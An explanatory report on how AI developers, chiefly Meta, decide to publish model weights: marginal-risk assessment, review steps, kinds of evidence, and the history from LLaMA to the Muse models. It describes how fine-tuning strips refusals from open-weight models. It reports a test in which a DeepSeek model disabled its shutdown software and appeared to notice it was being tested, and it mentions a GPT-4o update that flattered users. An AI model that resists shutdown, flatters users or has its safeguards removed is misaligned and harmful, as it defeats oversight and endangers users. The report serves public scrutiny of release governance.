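# How AI developers internally decide to release open-weight models

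## What is decided when a developer publishes a model's weights, and how do outsiders learn of it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and many models from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. Someone inside each company agreed to release the weights, but companies disclose far less about that decision than about the models themselves.

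Most people instead use AI through a hosted service. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) and receive only the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access. They range from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, APIs and services that let customers retrain a hosted model, to downloadable weights and finally to weights, training data and code released together without restrictions. "Open source" properly describes only this last level. Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to Llama and does not release its training code, so the report classes it as open-weight.

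### Why the decision differs from an ordinary product launch

A developer can withdraw a faulty model that it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, then returned to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this episode with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw that model. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, can delete a listing, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.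 According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and it still circulates widely although its original listing is gone. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which defends open release, acknowledges that withdrawal may be impossible once a danger is discovered.

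The company also loses most of its safeguards. Providers of hosted models usually filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and close the accounts of people who break the rules. These safeguards run on the provider's servers and aren't included with the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the person who downloads both can leave the filter off. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

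That leaves the safeguards the developer has trained into the model itself, chiefly its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can weaken these by fine-tuning, or continuing to train the model on a small set of new examples. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode refusals unintentionally. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose refusals someone has removed.

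Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer than defences added after training, because the model never learns the material and a later user has to supply it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that filtering is ten times as effective as those defences, though it may weaken useful abilities. A developer has to choose filtering before training starts, and so makes part of the release decision months before anyone proposes a release.

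Users trick hosted models into harmful answers too, and some services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model have let them strip its safeguards. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run or retrain, which keeps most people from altering them. But as Tse and colleagues point out, one well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. Open and hosted models therefore differ in degree on misuse, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model and can't recall published weights, which is why the tests before release matter so much. Those tests have to cover what others could turn the model into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise concludes that a worst-case assessment must examine the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Developers who attempt this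 use adversarial fine-tuning, in which they retrain their own model to be as dangerous as they can make it and then measure how dangerous it is.

### Marginal risk

Test results need a baseline for comparison. A model that can explain how to break into a network may add no risk if a search engine and ten other models already explain it equally well. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

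Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack and 20 succeed with the tools they have now. A company estimates that 23 would succeed if it published its new model and users removed the refusals. The marginal risk of publication is then three extra successful attacks a year. If the company expects 21 successes when it offers the model only through a monitored service, publishing the weights instead adds two. If only 12 people would have succeeded without any AI, then AI as a whole, including the published model, adds 11.

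The three answers differ because they use different baselines. A developer that wants to publish benefits from choosing the baseline that gives the smallest number, and the usual choice, the best open-weight models already available, rises whenever a rival publishes a better one. Small increases from successive releases also add up. If five companies in turn each add three successful attacks a year, the yearly total goes from 20 to 35, though each company could truthfully report that its own release added little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same warning about successive releases, without these figures.

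Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the fullest method for such an assessment in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, gathers evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six incomplete. Applying the method themselves, they judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The first judgement, from early 2024, is now dated, because in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

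Kapoor and colleagues also say that marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Someone still has to weigh the risk against those benefits and downsides, and whether open release is wise in general is still publicly disputed.

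### The steps a release can pass through

Developers have no shared standard for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes the decision as resting solely on their own judgement. Companies' published accounts suggest seven steps, though a company may merge or skip some of them.

The process starts when a research team, a product team or an executive proposes publishing a certain model by a certain date. Outsiders rarely learn who proposed it or why. The company then tests the model. Outsiders learn most about this stage, usually from a model card (some companies call it a system card), which is published with the model and reports its tests, limits and intended use. A review body inside the company, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, examines the evidence. Outsiders often know that this body exists, but not what it advised.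 External reviewers, who are people or organisations outside the company, check the company's tests or run their own. The company may name them, and they sometimes publish their own findings.

Next, a person or body with the authority to release the model gives final approval. Others may give influential advice, but that is not approval. The approval usually leaves no trace beyond the release itself. Publication is the only step everyone can see. Follow-up covers what the developer and outsiders do afterwards, such as running further tests, reporting misuse, and issuing corrected versions, which users are free to ignore.

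Thinking Machines, the American company led by Mira Murati, is an unusually well-documented example. It published the weights of a model called Inkling on 15 July 2026, with a smaller version to follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). About two weeks later the company explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Its staff had run internal tests on weapons knowledge, hacking and general misuse, and four outside organisations had early access: Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. The company had also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more capable in dangerous fields than open-weight models already in circulation. "We concluded", the company wrote, that release was not likely to add material risk. The post describes the testing and outside review in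 some detail but doesn't specify who "we" refers to, so readers can't tell from it alone whether a safety team, the chief executive or a committee made the decision.

In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually, for instance by offering a hosted service before a download, and can stop between stages. Each stage requires its own decision, and only the last, to publish the weights, is irreversible. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before it opened access more broadly, and published the full weights last.

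### What counts as evidence

Because so much happens out of sight, the kind of source matters as much as its content. The sources below are ranked from strongest to weakest by how well they can establish what happened before a particular release.

| Rank | Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Court filings | What staff wrote at the time, where a party attaches internal messages or memos | The whole file, since each party picks its exhibits; a bare allegation proves only that someone made it |
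| 2 | Testimony and letters to legislators | A named person's or company's answer, with possible legal penalties for lying | Anything the legislators did not ask about |
| 3 | Reviewers' own statements | What a reviewer tested, with what access, and what they advised | What the company kept from them, or did with the advice |
| 4 | Research papers | Methods and results in enough detail for others to check | Who weighed the results and decided |
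| 5 | Model cards | The tests that a company chose to report for that model | The tests it ran and left out |
| 6 | Executives' interviews | Motives, and sometimes who had the last word | Whether colleagues would give the same account |
| 7 | Reports from unnamed insiders | Disputes and pressure that official documents omit | The source's position and motives, which readers cannot check |
| 8 | Safety frameworks | The rules a company has set itself | Whether anybody followed them for a given model |

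The order is a rule of thumb. A leaked memo that two news organisations have confirmed is worth more than a vague model card.

Safety frameworks come last, although companies draft them with great care. These are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. They often include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or block a release. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the company's framework as an outline of how it considers risk in release decisions. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a process in which a company compares its risk results with set tiers and checks its safeguards against the measured level of risk.

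All of this concerns what should happen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessments "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and draw on internal and external experts, but it does not specify which experts the company consulted about which model. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, as ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported it, requires explicit approval for some models and, before the company publishes the weights of its most capable ones, an internal record that they are safe enough, which outsiders do not get to read. Only a record of a particular release shows what did happen, and a framework is useful mainly for comparison with that record.

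If a developer does not mention safety tests, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether it ran any. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer wrote that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible, but granted that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results, adding that "we have no way to know".

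Later tests by outsiders have a similar limit. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, through DeepSeek's public interface, and took no money or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it was warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% where it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The results are good evidence about the product, but no evidence of what DeepSeek's staff knew on the day of release.

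### Three questions for every release

Three questions make it possible to compare developers. The first is who approved the release, meaning the person or body with the power to refuse it, not those who only gave advice. The second is how independent the reviewers were, including who employs or pays them, whether the people who wanted the release could overrule them, and whether they were free to publish their findings. The third is what the company disclosed about both the tests and the decision.

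Outsiders can answer each question from the company's own documents or from reporting on its inner workings, but quite often they have no answer. Thinking Machines' account of Inkling discloses its tests well. It gives only partial information about the outside testers' independence, since it names them but not the terms they worked under, and it gives none about approval of the release.

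## Who decided to release Meta's Llama models?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made the final decision to publish Llama 2, according to Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. LeCun's is the clearest public statement about who approved a Llama release. The evidence for the first LLaMA is press reporting based mostly on unnamed insiders. The evidence for Llama 3 and Llama 4 is published tests and, from February 2025, a written procedure in which Meta does not name the people who decide.

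### The first LLaMA, February 2023

Meta's research lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), had published its work for years before language models caused much concern. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, which generated fake citations and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the researchers shut it down after three days of criticism. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later.

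LeCun's researchers in Paris soon had another model, Genesis, nearly ready and asked for permission to release it openly. Meta's legal and policy teams objected. The New York Times (2023), citing five people familiar with the discussions, reported that they reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms after the 2016 election. They warned that Meta would be blamed if people with bad intentions used the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told him that an open approach could attract regulators who were already targeting the company. LeCun argued that openness would draw researchers and developers to Meta's technology and help the company catch up.

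In late January 2023, Zuckerberg told executives that he would reorganise parts of Meta around AI, and he wanted to release a project quickly. Genesis became LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI. Nover's *Why Meta opened up* describes the outcome as Zuckerberg agreeing with LeCun.

That is only partly right, because Meta did not release the model openly. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use. The result fell between what LeCun wanted and what the lawyers wanted, but nobody has shown that the lawyers' objections caused it. LeCun gave a different reason on X, saying that the public reaction had been vicious the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone. He later told senators that Meta also restricted access to find out what people would use the model for.

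Meta gave access to about 4,000 outside researchers and received more than 100,000 requests. The restriction failed within days, when somebody posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. It was soon circulating on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, with little effect. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to contain the model "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

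On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg, arguing that Meta should have expected the leak and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment beforehand (U.S. Senate, 2023). As an example of how little LLaMA resisted misuse, they said it complied when asked to write a note posing as somebody's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. They also asked whom Meta had consulted inside and outside the company about the risk of wider circulation, how it had decided to release the model to researchers, and whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public.

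The senators based their charge that Meta had done no assessment on what was missing from the model card and the research paper. They had no internal evidence, which is presumably why they wrote "appears". Still, Meta did not publicly rebut them by describing an assessment. Zuckerberg declined to comment, VentureBeat reported, and told staff at a company-wide meeting that Meta remained committed to an open, science-based approach. Later that month VentureBeat reported that the company was pressing ahead with a version that businesses could use. The senators had asked for answers by 15 June, and no written reply from Meta seems to be public.

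LeCun came closest to answering them in September, when he spoke to a different Senate committee. He said that open language models had been around for three years before LLaMA and that the harm people feared had not happened. This is an argument about marginal risk, based on experience with weaker models. It explains why Meta thought a release was tolerable, but LeCun did not say who had made that judgement or when.

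### Llama 2, July 2023

The leak changed the internal debate by showing how many people wanted the model. Developers and companies wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and Meta's leaders began holding weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly.

LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, wanted a wide release. They believed that outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, at a time when Meta seemed well behind its rivals. LeCun also pushed for a licence that allowed commercial use. "I advocated for this internally," he told Fortune (2024). According to Goldman, unnamed executives objected that customers used to a free product might never pay for one, and that Meta could face legal trouble if somebody used the model for hacking. The leadership thus considered misuse largely as a question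 of liability.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, recalled that Zuckerberg consulted "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle". According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and for most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a condition aimed mainly at Meta's largest competitors.

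LeCun's account may be biased or misremembered, because he had argued for the release, had reason to be pleased with the result, and was speaking more than a year later. But he was close to the discussions, Al-Dahle's recollection is consistent with his, and Zuckerberg announced the decision himself. Zuckerberg is also Meta's controlling shareholder, so nobody else inside the company could overrule him. LeCun was an influential adviser but did not have the power to approve the release. LeCun (2023) said in his written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, that his work did not involve developing products or policies.

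The timing of the decision is less clear. In June 2023 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the discussion inside Meta was mostly about how to release the next model, The Decoder reported, though he did not commit to opening it. Goldman describes the weekly calls as being about whether to open it at all. Perhaps Zuckerberg had largely made up his mind while others were still arguing. He also said that current systems were too weak for open release to be very dangerous, but that Meta would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people.

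The fullest public description of the review of Llama 2 is LeCun's answer to Senator Martin Heinrich on 19 September 2023, in the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Heinrich had asked whether Meta's safety team, or any developer's, could understand the risks well enough to know whether opening a model was a good idea. LeCun said that Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data and that people had spent thousands of hours red teaming the model, which means attacking it on purpose to make it produce harmful output. The red teamers belonged to a group "independent from the group that actually designed and trained the system", and LeCun named Meta's Responsible AI organisation as having that job. He said Meta then gave limited access to hackers at the DEF CON security conference, corrected the problems they found, and offered rewards to outsiders who reported weaknesses.

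The DEF CON testing on LeCun's list cannot have informed the decision, because it took place in August 2023, about three weeks after Meta published the weights. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reports that Meta said on release day that third parties had already carried out adversarial tests. But LeCun answered a question about judgement with a list of tests, and did not say what the Responsible AI group had advised or whether it could have stopped the release. He described the group as independent of the engineers who built the model, but did not address whether it was also independent of the executives who wanted to publish it.

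### The tests behind Llama 3

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the Llama 3.1 models, including one with 405 billion parameters, or weights, that July. By then FAIR and the product-focused AI team both reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the research paper that accompanied the July release, describes two uplift tests. An uplift test measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it.

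To test whether the model helped with cyberattacks, Meta recruited 62 volunteers inside the company, 31 with experience of offensive security and 31 novices. Each volunteer attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither novices nor experts completed significantly more of the attack with the model's help. Because the unaided challenge came first, practice should, if anything, have made the model look more useful than it was, which makes the result a little more convincing. But with only 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

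The researchers also let two versions attempt the stages of a ransomware attack without human help. The models could scan a network and identify open services, but neither got into the vulnerable machine in any run (20 for the smaller version and 23 for the larger).

In the test for chemical and biological weapons, pairs of participants had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, covering how they would acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver an agent. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. A control group used only the internet. The other pairs also had a Llama 3 model equipped with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success, then reconciled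 their scores through a structured process. The researchers found no significant uplift from Llama 3, whether they pooled all the results or separated them by model size or type of weapon. They concluded that there was a low risk that releasing Llama 3 would increase the danger of such attacks.

This is a serious design by the standards of 2024, and the baseline was demanding. Meta compared its model with the internet alone, when a comparison with rival language models would have made any added risk look smaller. The reporting is weaker. Meta does not state how large the difference between the groups was or how many teams took part in the weapons study, saying only that a preliminary study had confirmed the sample was large enough. It also does not mention adversarial fine-tuning, so the results may understate what people could do with a copy of the model that had been altered to stop refusing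 requests.

The researchers also don't say who received their assessment, whether anyone disputed it, or what result would have led Meta to hold the model back. The closest they come to identifying a decision-maker is the phrase "We assess." Zuckerberg published his reasons for open release in July 2024. According to Goldman, he wrote that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models, and that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed technology. These are reasons for a general policy, and Meta could have written them without seeing any test of Llama 3.1.

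An internal memo is good evidence that Meta staff took at least one legally dangerous question about Llama up to the chief executive's level and received an answer. The memo was among filings unsealed in January 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a group of authors sued the company for training Llama on their books without permission. It records that, after an escalation to "MZ", Meta's generative AI team had approval to use LibGen, a pirate library of books and papers, for Llama 3. Zuckerberg said in his deposition that he had not really heard of LibGen. The memo concerns training data, and it does not show whether anyone escalated safety test results or how Meta approved the release of the weights.

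### The Frontier AI Framework, February 2025

Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of international pledges by AI companies, in May 2024. To carry them out, it published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025. Version 1.1 of the framework (Meta, 2025) describes how Meta intends to make decisions about its most capable models. It covers only catastrophic outcomes involving cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, or a small group without much skill producing a known chemical or biological weapon.

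During planning, the first stage, Meta's staff describe what they expect the new model to do and choose a "reference class" of comparable models, from Meta and other companies, to track it against. If they expect it to be far more capable than any existing model, they work out what new dangers it might bring. They break each catastrophic outcome into threat scenarios, the essential steps toward it, and list the abilities a model would need to carry them out.

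Meta tests models throughout training, choosing the tests as the model's abilities develop rather than using a fixed set. Staff are supposed to consider how Meta plans to release the model and what software tools an attacker could add to it. This should make the tests harder for an open-weight model, but the main text does not commit Meta to adversarial fine-tuning. Meta's list of possible safeguards includes further training, filters against misuse, blocking by country, and staged release.

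The results place the model at one of three levels.

| Level | Meta's finding | Consequence | Access inside Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not help significantly towards a threat scenario | Meta may release it, with safeguards that depend on the tests and the release plan | Depends on the release plan |
| High | The model helps significantly but does not make any complete scenario possible | Meta does not release it, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
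| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot remove that risk in the planned use | Meta stops development | A small number of experts |

If a model appears to reach the critical level, Meta pauses development, tries to reduce the risk, and investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and tests the model again, which can move the model down to high. Otherwise, development stays paused until Meta finds adequate safeguards. There is a reasonable argument for retesting, since a model may solve one hard step in making a weapon while several others remain, but the process also lets Meta revise the test after a model has failed it. Moving a model down to high has little immediate effect on publication, because a model at that level must also stay inside the company.

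By Meta's definition, a model can "uniquely enable" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a competitor had already published a model that could run an investment scam from the first message to the transfer of the money, a new Llama with the same ability would not uniquely enable the scam. The high level also takes existing models into account, because Meta defines an uplift study as one in which the control group has existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". The Llama 3 studies had left AI models out of the control group. Under the 2025 definition, Meta is in effect measuring marginal risk, against a baseline that rises as rivals release better models.

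Meta does not set a numerical threshold for "significant" uplift because it considers the science of testing not advanced enough to set one. Experts discuss the evidence, including with outsiders "where appropriate", and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment.

Before release, the research and product teams that built the model review the risk that remains after safeguards. A team of reviewers from several disciplines, drawn from elsewhere in the company, joins them "as needed", but the procedure does not give these reviewers a vote or a veto. "A leadership team" then asks for more testing, requires further safeguards, or approves the model. Meta does not say who sits on the leadership team, whether it includes the head of the product, or whether Zuckerberg has the last word. The procedure also includes no way for an objection to reach Meta's board.

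Meta's treatment of benefits also favours release. For models below the critical level, Meta weighs benefits along with risks, and it concedes that both are hard to quantify and that some subjective judgement is unavoidable. It counts open release itself as a benefit because, in its view, published weights let outsiders see how a model works and test it independently, which builds trust and improves the science of assessing risk. Outside researchers do learn a great deal from downloadable models, but this benefit is much the same for every model. Meta also says it intends to keep releasing models openly, and a leadership team that starts from that intention is mostly looking for reasons not to publish. Meta does not explain in the main text how it weighs its inability to take the weights back.

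### Llama 4, April 2025

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, two months after it adopted the framework. It has since begun keeping its strongest models closed. Llama 4 should therefore be the best public test of how the framework worked for an open release.

Meta published little about how it decided to release Llama 4. The models came with a model card but no research paper like the one for Llama 3. In the card, Meta reports that it identified the abilities an attacker would need, tested Llama 4 and comparable models for them, and found that Llama 4 did not introduce risks that could plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. Both the method and the wording resemble the framework's. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta describes expert-designed tests and further red teaming but does not report the results. It does not say how many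 people took part in any uplift study or which of the framework's three risk levels it assigned. Because Meta released the models, it presumably rated them moderate, if it applied the framework at all.

Even that condition is uncertain, because the framework defines its scope in two ways. In the introduction, Meta applies it to models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models, but in the glossary it covers only models that exceed them. A model that only matched the most advanced ones would meet just the first definition, and Meta did not say which definition it used for Llama 4.

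A few weeks after Llama 4's release, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) cited internal documents showing that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire about a planned change and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system. The assessments covered new features and updates for apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions. According to the documents, the company was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety. NPR did not report that this would extend to decisions about publishing model weights, and the plan came too late to have affected Llama 4.

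## Why did Meta stop opening its strongest models?

A year after Llama 4, Meta launched its best model without publishing the weights. Insiders had told reporters that the company wanted a model it could sell. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later said the company was keeping its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Meta has since resumed publishing weights, but only for models a step behind its best. Readers can check part of Wang's explanation against Meta's own documents.

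### From Behemoth to Muse Spark

By July 2025 Meta had finished training Behemoth, which was to be the largest Llama 4 model, but was holding it back because it had performed poorly in internal tests. Meta had also set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of rebuilding its AI work. The New York Times reported that testing of Behemoth stopped when the lab opened, and that senior members of the lab discussed abandoning the model and developing a closed one instead. According to BusinessGhana's account of that report, Zuckerberg would still have had to approve the change. A spokesperson said that Meta's position on open-source AI had not changed, that it had never released everything it developed, and that it expected to train a mix of open and closed models.

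Zuckerberg told a podcast in 2024, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," and said Meta would not open a model if some qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. But the insiders said Meta delayed Behemoth because it was disappointing, which is nearly the opposite of the change he had described.

Reporting in December pointed more plainly to a commercial motive. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was personally involved in day-to-day AI work and was steering the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. People familiar with the plans said that a model code-named Avocado might launch closed in the spring, so that Meta could control it tightly and sell access. They linked this control to sales, though it can also serve safety.

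Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, much as those sources had predicted. Anyone could use it through Meta's AI app and website, and selected customers got a private preview of the API. Zuckerberg promised on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that Wang also spoke of plans to open future versions. It attributed the closed launch to Meta's need to start earning back its enormous spending on data centres and staff. *Life After Llama* also gave a commercial explanation, that Meta could use the API to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Both explanations are journalists' inferences, though they fit what insiders had told Bloomberg.

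Muse Spark was also much stronger than its predecessors. It scored 52 at launch on an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking service, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and ranked among the top five models tested. A stronger model is easier to sell, and publishing its weights is more dangerous, so the improvement gave Meta both a business reason and a safety reason to keep the model closed.

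### A partial return to open weights

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Published |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). The day Meta released the model, Zuckerberg published an essay promising more open models "soon" and urging the US government to remove regulatory obstacles to them.

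Meta seems to have decided which of its larger models to open based on how new they were. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, it had not decided whether to publish the weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Muse Spark Open, which appears to be version 1.2, came out three days after Muse Wonder became Meta's strongest model.

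Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Retraining it takes much more equipment, but small groups can now afford to run a model this size.

TechCentral.ie, reporting on a Bloomberg interview, paraphrased Wang as saying that Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The paraphrase leaves both reasons vague. Security could mean preventing misuse or keeping Meta's technology away from rivals. Performance isn't obviously a safety reason, and he may have meant that the biggest models run well only in large data centres. Wang also said that he expected open-source AI to dominate the field, that its centre of gravity should stay in the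 United States, and that he would be glad to see Chinese developers use Muse Spark Open. He probably wasn't very worried about misuse of that model, though he may have been worried about Muse Wonder.

Meta also releases open-weight models to compete with Chinese companies. These companies lead the market for such models, and Meta presented Muse Spark Open as a rival to Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). To compete, Meta had to release a good model, but not necessarily its best. EU law gave it no extra reason to release its best, since the exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk.

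The licences also suggest commercial motives. Meta published Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, but released the far more valuable Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. Meta describes the commercial terms as "limited" and says they let many developers use the model for free. Those who can't are presumably larger firms, as with Llama 2. Such a restriction protects revenue but does very little against misuse, because someone planning a crime with a downloaded model will not respect its licence.

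Meta charges developers 4 dollars per million tokens (fragments of text) that they send to Muse Wonder and 20 dollars per million that it produces, and reserves Muse Wonder Full for subscribers who pay 50 or 200 dollars a month, according to Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »*. If Meta published the weights, other hosting companies could offer the same model for less, as several now do with Muse Spark Open.

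Keeping Muse Wonder closed is also in tension with Zuckerberg's public position. He has argued against a few companies controlling advanced AI, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* noted, and has suggested on a podcast that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous.

### The rules that now apply

On the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta replaced its 2025 Frontier AI Framework with a revised version. According to Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new standards apply to open releases, controlled API access and closed models alike.

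Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces the unnamed "leadership team" that approved models under the old rules with the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. They assign each model a risk level based on how it performs before safeguards. After Meta has added safeguards and assessed the remaining risk, one of them asks for more testing, requires further safeguards, or approves the model. The framework also makes deployment subject to the chief AI officer's approval, so it is not quite clear whether the director could approve a model alone. This makes little practical difference, because the director works under the chief AI officer's supervision.

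Wang, the chief AI officer, gives final approval and also leads the effort to build the models, so he has perhaps the strongest professional interest of any Meta executive in launching them. Employees who believe that Meta has broken its framework can report it confidentially, under a procedure that Meta was still developing in April. Their reports go to an internal governance team and also to Wang and the director, the two people most likely to have made the decision in question. The board oversees compliance in general terms, and Zuckerberg has no stated part in approving a model. He may still decide whether Meta opens its best models at all, a decision that the 2025 reporting attributed to him.

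Meta has also changed its rule for dangerous models. In 2025 it said it would not release a model rated high risk. It may now release one if it has added safeguards and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Release therefore depends on how strong the safeguards are, and most safeguards don't carry over to published weights.

Meta therefore set stricter tests for open models. When it considers publishing a model's weights, it has committed to training the model further in specific dangerous fields, a form of adversarial fine-tuning, to estimate the most it could do. It must also judge its safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model. If it opens a model that it first released closed, it must promptly update the model's safety report. These reports are supposed to explain why a model was released and how the release was recommended internally.

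Meta also defines several catastrophic outcomes relative to what people could do without advanced AI. Similar open models elsewhere could lower a model's rating under the 2025 framework, but on a strict reading of these definitions, they should no longer do so.

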